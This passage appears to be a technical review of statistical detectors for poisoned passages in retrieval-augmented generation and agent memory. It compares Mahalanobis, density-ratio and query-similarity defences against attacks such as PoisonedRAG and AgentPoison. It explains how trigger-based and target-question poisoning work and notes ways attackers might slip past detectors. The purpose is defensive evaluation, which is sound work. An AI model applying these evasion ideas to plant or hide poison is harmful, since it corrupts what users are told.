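Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) takes the squared distance to a Gaussian fitted to one class of normal data and subtracts the squared distance to a Gaussian fitted to all classes together. Directions in which the two Gaussians agree cancel out. Up to constants, RMD is the log ratio of the background density (all classes) to the normal density (one class).

The change raised the AUROC on the image task from 75% to 81%, and to 100% in the simulation. The paper also tests relative distance on text, where the task is to detect user requests that fall outside a known set of intents. With vectors from BERT, an early language model, relative distance scored 92.0%, compared with 75.5% for the ordinary version. After fine-tuning on the known intents, the advantage disappeared (97.6% against 97.9%), so the change seems to help mainly when the encoder hasn't been adapted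 to the data.

The background distribution is not a model of the attack, though. If the background in the example has variance 4 in both directions, the relative scores of A, B and C are 0, 15 and 15, so C still looks as suspicious as B.

**A classifier's odds.** A classifier trained to tell poisoned embeddings from clean ones also estimates the ratio, without modelling either density. Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues (2009), in *A Density-ratio Framework for Statistical Data Processing*, derive this from Bayes' theorem:

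r(x) = (n₀ / n₁) × P(poisoned | x) / P(clean | x)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of clean and poisoned training examples. The first factor removes the effect of the training mix. It also shows how misleading a raw probability can be. A perfect classifier trained on equal numbers would give B a 99.99% probability of being poisoned. If only one retrieved passage in 5,000 were poisoned, the correct figure would be about 70%.

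Classifiers estimate the density ratio poorly when the two groups are far apart, because almost any boundary in the gap separates the samples perfectly and the data hardly constrain the size of the ratio. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. They found that estimates broke down once the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio over samples from the first group, exceeded about 20 nats (units of natural logarithm). In a toy problem, the estimate was still far off with 10,000 samples, and exponentially more data reduced the error only linearly.

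The divergence in the example is 8.9 nats, and density-ratio estimates can already be wrong at about that level. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) shows visibly wrong estimates for two spherical Gaussians whose divergence works out to 9 nats. In 768 dimensions, shifting a spherical Gaussian by one standard deviation along every axis gives a divergence of 384 nats.

A poor estimate of the density ratio may matter less for a detector than it seems, since it can still rank poisoned passages above clean ones. The danger is poisoned passages that fall in the gap between the two distributions, where there is no training data to determine the right score. Rhodes and colleagues bridge the gap with a chain of intermediate datasets and multiply the ratios between neighbouring ones. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that the model for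 each ratio then has to score points unlike those it was trained on, and uses a single multi-class classifier instead.

**Direct least squares.** Unconstrained least-squares importance fitting (uLSIF) needs no labelled poison. It compares a clean reference set with an unlabelled mixture, such as all the passages retrieved in a week, and estimates

w(x) = p_clean(x) / p_mix(x)

Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, in *Efficient Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Non-stationarity Adaptation and Outlier Detection*, model w as a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps:

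ŵ(x) = Σₗ αₗ exp(−‖x − cₗ‖² / 2σ²)

The centres cₗ are up to 100 randomly chosen clean points. The method looks for the weights αₗ that minimise the average squared error over the mixture. Expanding the square gives

½ E_mix[(ŵ − w)²] = ½ E_mix[ŵ²] − E_clean[ŵ] + constant

The unknown w has dropped out, because averaging ŵ·w over the mixture is the same as averaging ŵ over the clean data. Both remaining terms are averages that the operator can compute from samples. Adding a penalty λ on large weights leads to a system of linear equations with the solution

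α = max(0, (H + λI)⁻¹ h)

where H holds the average products of pairs of bumps over the mixture, and h holds the average height of each bump over the clean data. Cross-validation chooses σ and λ.

Normal points have w close to 1 and outliers have w close to 0. If a share ε of the mixture is poisoned and the rest follows the clean distribution, then

w(x) = 1 / (1 − ε + ε r(x))

Since w falls as r rises, ranking passages from lowest w to highest is the same as ranking them by the Neyman–Pearson ratio. In principle, the operator therefore gets the best possible test without having seen the attack.

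Kanamori and colleagues tested outlier detection on 12 standard datasets, none of them text embeddings. They found that uLSIF had an average AUROC of 0.66, though it did worse than guessing on two of the datasets. A related method, KLIEP, had the highest average, 0.69, while logistic regression averaged 0.53, barely better than guessing. In a separate test with known ratios and at most 20 dimensions, estimating the ratio directly was much more accurate than fitting two densities.

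### Ten passages in 768 dimensions

Ten retrieved passages are too few for a retrieval-time detector to estimate the density ratio afresh for each query with those passages as the mixture.

Ten embeddings in 768 dimensions span at most nine directions around their mean, which leaves at least 759 directions with no variance to measure. A classifier with a flat boundary can separate any 769 points in general position (roughly, with no special alignments) in this space, however they are labeled. It could therefore perfectly separate ten retrieved passages from 759 reference passages even if all of them were clean, and the huge odds it produced would not indicate poisoning.

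Retrieving more passages per query would solve only part of the problem. The retriever picks passages that resemble the query, so even clean results cluster in one small part of the embedding space. A density ratio between those results and the whole store would mostly detect the query's topic.

Pooling passages over many queries helps with both difficulties. Suppose one query in 1,000 contains the trigger and each such query retrieves one poisoned passage among five, so that ε is 0.0002. In the two-dimensional example, the true w is then 0.30 at B and 1.00 at A and C, a clear dip. But 5,000 pooled passages would contain only one poisoned passage on average, which is too few to estimate a density. With 100,000 there would be about 20, enough to form a visible cluster in two dimensions but very few in 768. The operator would probably have to compress the embeddings first, which risks discarding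 the directions that distinguish poisoned passages from clean ones.

Pooling also delays detection until the attack has reached some users. Traffic can differ from the reference set even without an attack. If a company launches a product, passages about it will be common in the traffic but absent from last year's reference set, so their w will be low too. Estimates for rare clean passages such as C are also unreliable because they depend on very few samples. *Robust and Sparse Estimation of Unbounded Density Ratio under Heavy Contamination* (2025) notes that density-ratio estimates aren't robust where densities are small, and optimised triggers lead to such regions.

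An operator who assumes a known attack can make up for the shortage of poisoned examples by running published attacks against a copy of the store, collecting thousands of poisoned embeddings and training a classifier on them. How well the classifier detects new attacks depends on whether their triggers lead to the same region of embedding space as the simulated ones. AgentPoison searches for a new trigger for each target, so the regions could differ, but Chen and colleagues found that triggers often transfer between encoders, which gives some reason to think the regions may be similar.

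A compromise that needs far less data is to reduce each passage to one score, such as its similarity to past queries, and estimate the ratio of its distributions over clean and poisoned passages. Gowda points out that if both distributions are Gaussian (with equal variances, in the simplest case), the ratio rises steadily with the score. A threshold on the score is then the Neyman–Pearson test among tests that use only that score.

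### The nearest evidence from text

No one appears to have published a test of a density-ratio estimator on the embeddings of retrieved passages. The closest work is a scorer that Kumar and Sahaym trained to output a calibrated probability that a retrieved passage is poisoned. This probability amounts to a density ratio for whatever features the scorer uses.

The most informative comparison comes from general text anomaly detection, where the anomalies are texts from another source, not attacks. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested whether the embeddings of a model that summarises BBC news could be used to detect inputs from other sources. They fitted the clean Gaussian to 10,000 BBC articles and a background Gaussian to 10,000 web-crawl pages. They also trained a logistic regression to separate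 BBC articles from web pages and used its log-odds as a score. The table gives the AUROC of each method on the input texts.

| Source of the unfamiliar texts | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Classifier log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.997 |
| News from 38 publishers | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.959 |
| Reddit stories | 0.974 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Casual dialogue | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

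All three scores easily separated texts of a different kind from the clean data. The ratio scores were most useful on other news, which resembles the clean data much more closely. That case is closer to poisoning, since a planted passage usually has to look as though it belongs in the store. The classifier performed well even though it was trained to distinguish the clean data from general web text, not from the sources in the test.

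The advantage depends on the anomaly differing from clean text in some consistent way. In a parallel experiment on translation, none of the three methods detected legal text as out-of-distribution, with AUROCs of 0.51, 0.39 and 0.49. The legal texts shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other test set did. An attacker may be able to avoid detection in a similar way by writing in the store's vocabulary.

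Research on prompt injection, in which a user's input contains hostile instructions, provides some support for classifiers trained on known attacks. In *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (2024), a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) using OpenAI embeddings detected 87.0% of malicious prompts, and 86.7% of the prompts it flagged were malicious. Both figures are for attacks like those in its training data, and the second would be much lower in traffic where attacks are rare.

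### Setting the threshold

To detect poisoned passages with a score, the operator must pick a threshold. Three of the published defences that Kumar and Sahaym re-tested use a quantile of clean scores, while others use fixed cut-offs or rules. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the operator scores a set of clean passages and sets the threshold at the value that 99% of their scores fall below. This method needs no poisoned examples and works for any score.

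In the two-dimensional example, 99% of clean passages have a squared Mahalanobis distance below 9.2, so a detector with that threshold flags B and C, which both score 16. After shrinkage with β = 0.1, B scores 9.1 and would fall below the old threshold. But shrinkage also lowers the 99th percentile of the clean scores to just under 8, so a recalculated threshold still flags B, though by a smaller margin. Any change to the encoder, the reference set or β requires a new threshold.

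The threshold should be set on clean passages that were not used to fit the mean and covariance. Xian and colleagues use the same passages for both and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores. Those passages score lower than new clean ones will because the mean and covariance were fitted to them. With exactly Gaussian data, 10,000 passages, 768 dimensions and no shrinkage, this threshold would flag about half of all new clean passages instead of 5%. Shrinkage should reduce the effect, but setting the threshold on held-out passages removes it.

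The held-back passages also have to resemble the passages the detector will score. For a detector that runs at retrieval, they have to be clean passages that real queries retrieved, since a random sample of the store has a different distribution. There also have to be enough of them. With 200 scores, only two lie above the 99th percentile, and the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.8%.

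Kumar and Sahaym compared nominal and actual false-alarm rates on four document collections, using target-question poison in the style of PoisonedRAG and thresholds set on clean retrieved passages. A filter based on text predictability had a nominal rate of 1% and an actual rate of 0.3%. For RAGuard, which combines predictability with similarity to the query, the rates were 10% and 9.8%. For DRS, a relative of the Mahalanobis score that measures shifts along the directions in which clean passages vary least, they were 1% and 10.3%.

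DRS had the smallest calibration set, the top 50 clean passages split in half. If that left 25 scores for setting the threshold, a new clean passage would score above all of them about 4% of the time, so sample size may explain part of the gap. The rest could come from the low-variance directions, which are the hardest to estimate.

Some detectors set the threshold at the clean mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, as Gowda's does when a new memory arrives. Estimating this threshold takes fewer samples than estimating an extreme quantile, but the false-alarm rate then depends on the shape of the score distribution. With a multiple of 2, the rate is 2.3% if the scores are Gaussian but could be as high as 20% otherwise.

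A fixed probability threshold can miss most poisoned passages even when the scorer ranks passages well. When Kumar and Sahaym padded poisoned medical passages with shuffled words to match the length of clean ones, their trained scorer still had an AUROC of 0.953. But at its original threshold, which they had derived from the relative weights of misses and false alarms, its miss rate rose from zero to 98.6%. Moving the threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate reduced the miss rate to 32.1%.

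## Experiments that measure distance from clean passages

Published tests that use distance from clean passages to detect poisoned ones have had mixed results. In one, a Mahalanobis score detected nearly every poisoned passage. In another, a local version of the score ranked a poisoned passage above a clean one only 80% to 88% of the time. The tests used different attacks and reference sets, which probably explains more of the gap than the difference in formulas does.

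### A detector for questions known in advance

The largest test is by Xian and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025). Their attack appends text of the attacker's choice to a question that users are likely to ask. They call these questions triggers, but each is a complete question with no separate trigger phrase, so the experiments cover only target-question attacks.

The team crossed three stores, three encoders, five sets of questions and five kinds of planted text, which makes 225 combinations.

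| Part of the set-up | Options |
|---|---|
| Store | Medical textbooks (126,000 passages), StatPearls clinical articles (301,000), a sample of PubMed abstracts (2 million) |
| Encoder | Contriever, MedCPT, and SPECTER, which is trained on scientific papers |
| Questions | Three sets from medical exams (1,089, 1,273 and 4,183 questions) and two from biomedical research (500 and 618) |
| Planted text | Invented personal details, invented diagnoses, and PoisonedRAG's false passages for questions from three general-knowledge datasets |

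The attacker doesn't need to know the exact questions in advance. When the team had GPT-4 write 100 questions that doctors might commonly ask, the attack succeeded about 92% of the time with Contriever and the PubMed sample. Success rates on legal questions ranged from 78% to 92%.

The 225 combinations are not fully independent. The team produced three documents for each kind of planted text, so the thousands of poisoned passages seem to share only 15 different texts. Some results also look oddly alike. Under MedCPT, 20 of the 25 retrieval rates for StatPearls match those for PubMed to two decimal places, although the PubMed sample is almost seven times as large and holds different material. Xian and colleagues take the similar rates across stores as a sign that the weakness is general, but a general weakness alone wouldn't normally produce such close agreement.

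The defender in this study runs the RAG service, has full access to the encoder and collects documents from public websites. The detector checks each document before it enters the store. It needs a list of questions to protect and a set of clean documents associated with them, which the paper calls the anchor set. The defender fits the shrunken Mahalanobis score to the anchors and rejects any new document that scores above the 95th percentile of the anchors' scores.

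The Mahalanobis detector caught more than 98% of the planted passages under MedCPT and SPECTER, where vector length had failed. Under Contriever, it did about as well as vector length. The detection plots show three of the five kinds of planted text, and the team describes the results for the other two as similar.

### The price of a 95th-percentile threshold

Xian and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate alongside these detection rates. They set the threshold so that about 5% of the anchors lie above it, and the share of new clean documents above it is probably higher.

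Even a 5% false positive rate is high for a large store, because the detector would reject 100,000 of 2 million clean abstracts. If an attacker planted one passage for each of the 4,183 questions in the biggest exam set, only about 4% of the passages the detector flagged would be poisoned.

The real rate could be much worse, depending on which documents the operator screens. The anchors represent what the retriever should return for the protected questions, which may be a small part of the store. If the anchors are about heart drugs, the detector might reject a good article on skin disease because it lies far from their mean. The published method doesn't address this, but an operator could reduce the problem by scoring only the new documents that would rank near the top for at least one protected question.

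Listing the questions to protect is reasonable for a service with a narrow purpose. Xian and colleagues argue that medical queries follow standard patterns, which makes them easy for an attacker to guess. They should be easy for a defender to guess too. But a trigger attack affects every query that contains a certain word, which the defender doesn't know.

A broad sample of past queries might work as anchors if the trigger leads to an empty region of embedding space, as AgentPoison's does, because the poison should then be far from any sensible set of anchors. Xian and colleagues didn't test this, and Mahalanobis distance failed in a separate test on agent memory.

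### Why Mahalanobis distance worked where plain distance didn't

Xian and colleagues chose Mahalanobis distance because they expected planted passages to be nearly perpendicular to clean ones. The angles they measured are roughly consistent with this for Contriever but not for MedCPT, where the average angle between planted and clean passages can't be more than about 71 degrees. The detector still caught over 98% of the planted passages under MedCPT, so it doesn't seem to depend on their being nearly perpendicular to clean ones.

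Another comparison in the paper suggests a better explanation. When the team plotted scores for clean textbook passages and planted ones, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated the two groups, but vector length and plain distance did not.

If the planted passages aren't unusually far away in absolute terms, they must be displaced in directions where clean passages hardly vary. Mahalanobis distance gives those directions the most weight. The shrinkage experiment fits this explanation, since detection was best at the smallest values of β.

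It is less clear what those directions represent. Most of the planted passages join a medical question to text about something else, such as a student's email address or what people wear on a Dutch national holiday. Few textbook paragraphs open with an exam question, and even fewer then switch to an unrelated topic. Either difference alone could raise the score.

A good control would be a set of harmless documents with the same oddities, such as FAQ pages or articles that cover two unrelated topics. If the detector also flagged those, it would be detecting unusual documents in general. That could still be useful in a store of textbooks, but much less so in a company's internal files, where odd documents are common.

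The team's result for PoisonedRAG helps somewhat here, because that attack normally plants text relevant to the question. Their detector filtered out more than 95% of the attack's passages. But those passages have much the same form as the ones in the main experiments. Kumar and Sahaym examined PoisonedRAG's released code and found that it puts the target question at the start of every planted passage. The result therefore doesn't show whether the detector would catch a passage that answers the question without repeating it.

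### Looking only where clean passages barely vary

A detector could use only the low-variance directions if the useful evidence lies there. Xian, Wang, You and Qi proposed a method based on this idea, Directional Relative Shifts (DRS), in *Understanding Data Poisoning Attacks for RAG*, submitted to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations.

As Kumar and Sahaym describe the method, the defender takes the 50 highest-ranked clean passages for each query in a set and finds the principal axes of their embeddings. The score measures how far a new passage's embedding is shifted along the axes where the clean embeddings vary least. The threshold is the 99th percentile of the clean passages' scores.

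In the earlier two-dimensional example, where the clean cloud is wide and flat, a score of this kind would use only the vertical axis. If it divides the squared shift by the variance, B and C both score 16, the same as with the full Mahalanobis distance, and A scores 0. But a poisoned passage at (8, 0) would also score 0, even though it too is four standard deviations from the centre, because it differs from clean passages only along the horizontal axis, which the score ignores.

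Ignoring directions helps when there are many of them. Suppose the score used only the 50 axes with the least variance out of 768. Clean scores would average 50, with a standard deviation of 10. A shift of five standard deviations along one of those axes would put the passage's score two and a half standard deviations above the average, while the same shift is easy to miss in the full Mahalanobis distance.

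There is some reason to expect effective attacks to use those axes, because a planted passage has to outrank every clean one. Suppose a trigger shifts the query along some axis, and the attacker places the poison further out along it. Clean passages that already lie far out in that direction will also rank higher. In a store of 2 million passages with a Gaussian spread, the most extreme one is about five standard deviations out along that axis.

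When the most extreme clean passage lies five standard deviations from the mean along an axis, the shift an attacker needs to beat it depends on the spread along that axis. If the spread is large, five standard deviations is a long way, and the attacker may have to move the poisoned passage further still. If the spread is tiny, a small shift moves the poisoned passage past every clean one, but also puts it more than five standard deviations from the mean on an axis that DRS measures.

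This argument applies best to attackers who are free to choose their trigger. A target question or an everyday trigger word fixes the query's direction, and clean passages may vary a good deal along it. The attacker then has no particular reason to choose a low-variance direction.

DRS was tested on PoisonedRAG in medical question answering and on attacks against agents. The agent tests are especially relevant because attacks on agents, such as AgentPoison, often rely on a trigger phrase. The results are hard to judge, however, because Kumar and Sahaym note that no code was published and that the threshold was set on the same clean passages that define the directions, so the nominal 1% false-alarm rate describes only those passages. In their own tests, which used target-question poison, DRS missed at least 70% of the poisoned passages on all four document collections.

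DRS uses only a few directions, but it also needs a large reference set because low-variance directions are the hardest to estimate. Kumar and Sahaym first fitted it to 199 clean passages with a 384-dimensional encoder. With fewer passages than dimensions, the lowest-variance directions were mostly sampling noise, and the detector flagged 52% to 99% of clean passages, depending on the collection.

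They then followed the published recipe and took the top 50 passages for each of 20 queries, using half to define the directions and half to set the threshold. Each half has up to 500 passages, far more than the 25 that earlier seemed a possible reason for DRS's excess false alarms. Having too few threshold scores can therefore explain little of the gap between the nominal false alarm rate of 1% and the measured 10.3%.

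A more likely cause is that these passages came from only 20 queries. Passages retrieved for the same query tend to be alike, so these 500 may cover only a handful of subjects. A clean passage retrieved for a new query on a different subject can look shifted as a result. Adding more passages for the same 20 queries wouldn't help much, but adding more queries might. The anchor set that Xian and colleagues use has the same weakness, since it covers only the subjects of the chosen questions.

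### When a passage's neighbours are poisoned too

A detector can also define normal by the passages around the one it is scoring. A 2026 master's thesis from South Dakota State University tested this approach at retrieval time and compared it with a search for groups among the retrieved passages. It used Contriever on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with two attacks, PoisonedRAG and PoisonCraft, the second of which optimises its planted passages to be retrieved. Neither attack relies on a trigger phrase in the query.

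The distance score in the thesis is a local Mahalanobis distance, computed from the mean and covariance of a passage's neighbourhood. It can therefore work on a store that covers several subjects, and the defender doesn't have to list questions to protect. However, the method assumes that most of a passage's neighbours are clean, and the covariance is hard to estimate from a small neighbourhood.

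The alternative is spectral analysis of a similarity graph, where each retrieved passage is a node and each link is weighted by the similarity between the two passages it connects. The eigenvectors of the weight matrix can reveal a group of passages that are unusually similar to each other.

For example, suppose the retriever returns ten passages, five of them poisoned. The poisoned passages have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.3. Write W for the matrix of similarities, with zeros on the diagonal. By symmetry, its leading eigenvector has one value, a, for all the poisoned passages and another, b, for all the clean ones. These satisfy

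3.6a + 1.5b = λa

1.5a + 1.2b = λb

where λ is now the eigenvalue. The largest solution is λ ≈ 4.32, with a about 2.1 times b. A detector could flag passages with unusually high values in this eigenvector, without any clean reference set. It does have to assume that clean results are more varied than poisoned ones, which may fail if the store contains several copies of the same document.

Local Mahalanobis distance worked best on PoisonCraft, with an AUROC of 0.879 on Natural Questions and 0.801 on HotpotQA. For PoisonedRAG, the best method was spectral analysis, with an AUROC of 0.798 on Natural Questions. Spectral analysis also reduced that attack's success the most, while raising few false alarms. In the thesis, the embedding-based methods had lower false-alarm rates than EcoSafeRAG, a defence that filters passages by their meaning.

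These AUROCs are well above guessing but too low for a detector used alone. If poisoned and clean scores follow bell curves of equal width, then at a 5% false-alarm rate, an AUROC of 0.879 corresponds to a detection rate of about 50%, and AUROCs of 0.801 and 0.798 correspond to about a third. Actual detection rates can be higher or lower, depending on the shape of the score distributions.

The number of planted passages probably explains much of the difference between the attacks. PoisonedRAG plants five passages for each question, all supporting the same false answer. Each one's nearest neighbours are likely to be the other four, which pull the local mean towards the poison and make the poisoned passage look normal. The same repetition makes the five stand out in a similarity graph. Kumar and Sahaym similarly report that other defences that look for similar passages in the results kept most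 of their effect on PoisonedRAG after the question was removed from the start of each passage.

PoisonCraft's optimised text presumably falls in parts of the embedding space where ordinary writing doesn't, so each passage is unusual on its own. PoisonedRAG's fluent, relevant text is harder to detect by distance, even before its neighbours distort the reference that distance is measured from.

Xian and colleagues caught more than 95% of PoisonedRAG's passages with a distance score, perhaps partly because their anchors were assumed to be clean, so poisoned passages couldn't look normal just by being close to one another. The subject of the store may also matter. Medical reference text is fairly uniform, while the documents behind general-knowledge questions cover everything from films to geography, so a planted passage there is more likely to have ordinary passages near it. Measuring how much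 each factor contributes would require testing both detectors on the same store.

Both methods in the thesis could struggle to detect trigger attacks. Phantom uses a single document, so a spectral method would have no poisoned group to find, though a local distance would still compare the document with clean neighbours. AgentPoison's records cluster together, so a local distance could miss them because their nearest neighbours are also poisoned. If they fill all k places, the spectral method's similarity graph contains only one uniform group.

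## Experiments that compare passages with queries

The distance experiments provide little evidence about attacks with a trigger phrase. At least one detector that compares passages with queries has been tested directly on such an attack, when Gowda ran AgentPoison against MemSAD. MemSAD is based on the idea that a poisoned passage has to lie close to the queries it targets, and that clean passages are rarely so close.

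### Closeness to recent queries

MemSAD runs at storage time, when an agent is about to save a new memory entry. It keeps a list of recent queries and computes

s(x) = ½ maxᵢ cos(x, qᵢ) + ½ meanᵢ cos(x, qᵢ)

where x is the embedding of the new entry and the qᵢ are the embeddings of the recent queries. The maximum is high for an entry aimed at one query, and the mean is high for an entry that lies fairly close to many.

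To set the threshold, Gowda scored 50 clean entries against the same queries. MemSAD rejects a new entry if its score exceeds the mean of those clean scores by more than two standard deviations.

The main tests used a store of 1,000 synthetic entries, such as reminders, calendar events and user preferences, embedded with MiniLM in 384 dimensions. A second store included 82 real passages from Natural Questions. Gowda tested AgentPoison and two attacks that don't use a trigger, MINJA and InjecMEM. In MINJA, the attacker can only send queries, which lead the agent to store poisoned records. In InjecMEM, the attacker interacts with the agent only once.

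### With and without the trigger

MemSAD detected none of AgentPoison's poisoned entries when the recent queries were ordinary, and all of them when the queries contained the trigger. Gowda reports no false alarms in either case.

The similarities explain most of this. The poisoned entries had a cosine similarity of about 0.45 to ordinary queries and 0.78 to triggered ones. The threshold was about 0.48 with ordinary queries and 0.43 with triggered ones, presumably because the trigger moves queries away from clean entries. An entry with a similarity of 0.45 to every ordinary query would score just under the threshold and pass, but with a similarity of 0.78 to every triggered query, it would score far above the threshold.

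With ordinary queries, MemSAD missed every poisoned entry, although its AUROC was still 0.870 (0.822 in another table of the paper). In a smaller store of 200 entries, Gowda lowered the threshold to one standard deviation, which flagged 10% of clean entries but still no poisoned ones.

The 100% detection rate comes from only five poisoned entries, so it is compatible with a true rate as low as 48%. But MemSAD also detected all five with each of five other encoders, so the result is probably not specific to MiniLM.

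For the attacks without a trigger, the detection rate was 40% for MINJA and 20% for InjecMEM. In another of Gowda's tests, with fewer planted entries, the rates were 80% and 40%.

### Where the triggered queries would come from

The 100% detection rate requires the list of recent queries to include some that contain the trigger, and it normally won't include any when MemSAD runs. MemSAD checks an entry before the agent stores it, while the attacker has no reason to use the trigger until the entry is stored, and ordinary users are unlikely to type it by chance.

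A defender who already knew the trigger could find the poison more simply by running a few queries that contain the trigger and reading the retrieved passages. The 100% figure is evidence that the signal exists, but an operator probably couldn't expect to detect poison at that rate.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger might still get triggered queries by running AgentPoison against a copy of the system and using the triggers it finds. Gowda didn't test whether these triggers can substitute for the attacker's.

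The other option is to wait for the attacker to use the trigger, then score the stored entries again. One triggered query might be enough. Suppose the list holds 20 queries, one of them triggered, and a poisoned entry has a similarity of 0.78 to that one and 0.45 to the rest. Its maximum is 0.78 and its mean is 0.47, so it scores about 0.62, well above the threshold for ordinary queries. But the first triggered query may already have caused harm by then, unless the system checks the retrieved entries before the model reads them.

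### When the queries used for calibration don't match

MemSAD's false-alarm rate depends heavily on which queries the operator uses to set the threshold:

| Queries used to set the threshold | False alarms, AgentPoison test | False alarms, MINJA test |
|---|---|---|
| Same subjects as the real queries | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Half on the same subjects | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| Random | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| From another domain | 97.4% | 97.4% |

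Clean entries about a user's calendar have little similarity to queries about an unrelated subject such as chemistry. If the operator sets the threshold with chemistry queries, the threshold will be very low, and nearly every clean entry will exceed it when the detector compares entries with real queries. A milder form of this problem could occur when an agent's user changes jobs or takes up a new hobby.

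The AUROC on MINJA stayed at 0.914 in all four rows. Gowda concludes that the ranking doesn't depend on the calibration queries. That seems too strong, because comparing entries with different queries should change at least a few ranks. More likely, the ranking always used the same queries and only the threshold changed.

The rates of 9.0% and 13.8% for matched queries also conflict with the main results, where the false-alarm rate was 0.0% over 20 trials of 1,000 clean entries each. The zero rate is itself unexpected. Gaussian scores would give about 23 false alarms per 1,000 entries at this threshold, so the scores of the synthetic entries must have an unusually short upper tail.

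The conflict may come from a mix-up of encoders. The paper reports rates of 8.6% to 13.8% for BGE-Large, a bigger encoder, and zero for MiniLM, but the AUROCs next to the rates in the table are MiniLM's. Until someone re-runs the test, an operator should plan for the higher figures. At 9%, the agent would lose about one legitimate memory in eleven.

### The energy score and the distance baselines

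Gowda compared MemSAD with three general methods for detecting unusual inputs. Two of them, Mahalanobis distance and the distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour, compare an entry with clean entries. The third, the energy score, compares it with queries.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score for image classifiers, which output a number fᵢ(x) for each class i. The score is

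E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x) / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. Apart from the minus sign, this is a smooth version of the largest output. A familiar image usually gets a large output for some class, so its energy is low, while an unfamiliar image has high energy. With one standard classifier, the score reduced the rate at which unfamiliar images passed as familiar from 51% to 33%, compared with using the classifier's confidence.

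To apply this to memory, Gowda replaces the class outputs with the entry's similarities to the queries and reverses the sign, because a high similarity is now the suspicious case:

s(x) = T log Σᵢ exp(cos(x, qᵢ) / T)

The energy score is close to the maximum similarity when T is small and ranks entries by their mean similarity when T is large. It is therefore closely related to MemSAD's score, which gives the maximum and the mean equal weight.

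For example, suppose there are 20 queries, and one entry has a similarity of 0.8 to one query and 0.2 to the others, while a second entry has a similarity of 0.35 to all 20. The first entry scores higher at a temperature of T = 0.1 (0.80 against 0.65), but the second scores higher at T = 1 (3.35 against 3.24). A low temperature is therefore better for detecting attacks on one query, and a high one for detecting attacks on many.

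The table gives the AUROC for each attack, using triggered queries for AgentPoison and ordinary queries for the others. The last column gives the share of AgentPoison entries that each method detected at its own threshold.

| Method | AgentPoison | MINJA | InjecMEM | AgentPoison detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemSAD | 1.000 | 0.914 | 0.816 | 100% |
| Energy score | 0.945 | 0.969 | 0.698 | 40% |
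| Nearest neighbours | 0.533 | 0.786 | 0.534 | 0% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.420 | 0.694 | 0.452 | 100% |

The Mahalanobis detector caught all the poison only because it flagged almost everything, including 96.4% of clean entries.

Both methods that use queries did well on AgentPoison, while both that use only clean entries performed at about chance level or worse. Gowda gave every method the same triggered queries to make the comparison fair, but methods that measure distance from clean entries don't use queries. The test therefore compares detectors with access to the trigger to detectors without it. On ordinary queries, MemSAD's AUROC fell to between 0.82 and 0.87, and it detected no poisoned entries.

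### Why Mahalanobis distance failed here

Mahalanobis distance caught over 98% of planted passages in some of the medical tests by Xian and colleagues, but it failed on agent memory. Gowda attributes this failure to memory entries being too diverse. A reminder to buy milk and a note about a server setting have little in common, and a single Gaussian wide enough to cover both will also cover the poisoned entries.

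Diversity can explain a poor ranking, but not a false-alarm rate of 96.4%, because a threshold set on diverse clean entries should let most other diverse entries through. The small size of the reference set is a better explanation. If Gowda fitted the covariance to the same 50 clean entries that MemSAD used, at least 335 of the 384 dimensions had no measured variance. New clean entries would then look extremely unusual, as they did when Kumar and Sahaym fitted DRS to too few passages.

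The medical detector benefited from shrinkage and had an easier task, because its anchors are much less spread out than a user's assorted memories. Choosing the anchors by question also gives the detector information about the queries, even though its formula doesn't include them. In that respect it resembles MemSAD with the right queries.

The version of AgentPoison in this test may also have favoured MemSAD. The original attack moves its poison away from clean records. Gowda's version instead adds an optimised trigger to what the paper calls a centroid passage, presumably one central to the targeted queries. A central passage should get a normal distance score, which would explain why the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance is below 0.5.

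Two other results fit this reading. Ordinary queries retrieved the poison 25% of the time, which is a lot for an attack that is supposed to stay hidden. And another of Gowda's defences, which flags entries by their mean similarity to 16 prepared questions about the agent's domain, detected all the AgentPoison entries at a false-alarm rate of 1% without using the trigger. (That result is less impressive than it looks, because Gowda chose the threshold partly by its detection rate on poisoned passages of this kind.)

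MemSAD without the trigger would probably do worse on poison in an empty region of embedding space, because that poison would be even less similar to ordinary queries. Distance from clean entries would probably detect it better. Neither detector has been tested on such poison.

### Using the live query

A detector that runs at retrieval time always has at least one relevant query, the one that just retrieved the passage. If that query contains the trigger, the detector has the information MemSAD lacks at storage time, even if nobody knows what the trigger is.

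The simplest way to use the live query is to drop any result that is unusually similar to it. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tests such a filter.

This 2026 paper presents an attack on systems that retrieve medical images and text. On a set of chest X-rays, the poison often stayed in the top results despite the filter. The attack places its images near the centres of dense clusters, where they look like typical examples, so they can be retrieved without extreme similarity.

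At least with Contriever, the filter might work better against passages that repeat the question than against passages that are retrieved when a query contains an everyday trigger word.

### Masking parts of the passage

A passage's embedding can be close to a query's because the whole passage is relevant or because a few words bring it close. The RAGMask defence, from *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025), is meant to tell these cases apart at retrieval time.

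The system retrieves more passages than it needs. It divides each one into segments of m tokens, masks one segment at a time, and embeds each masked version. If masking a segment lowers the passage's similarity to the query by δ or more, the system removes that segment. It then reranks the trimmed passages and keeps the top k.

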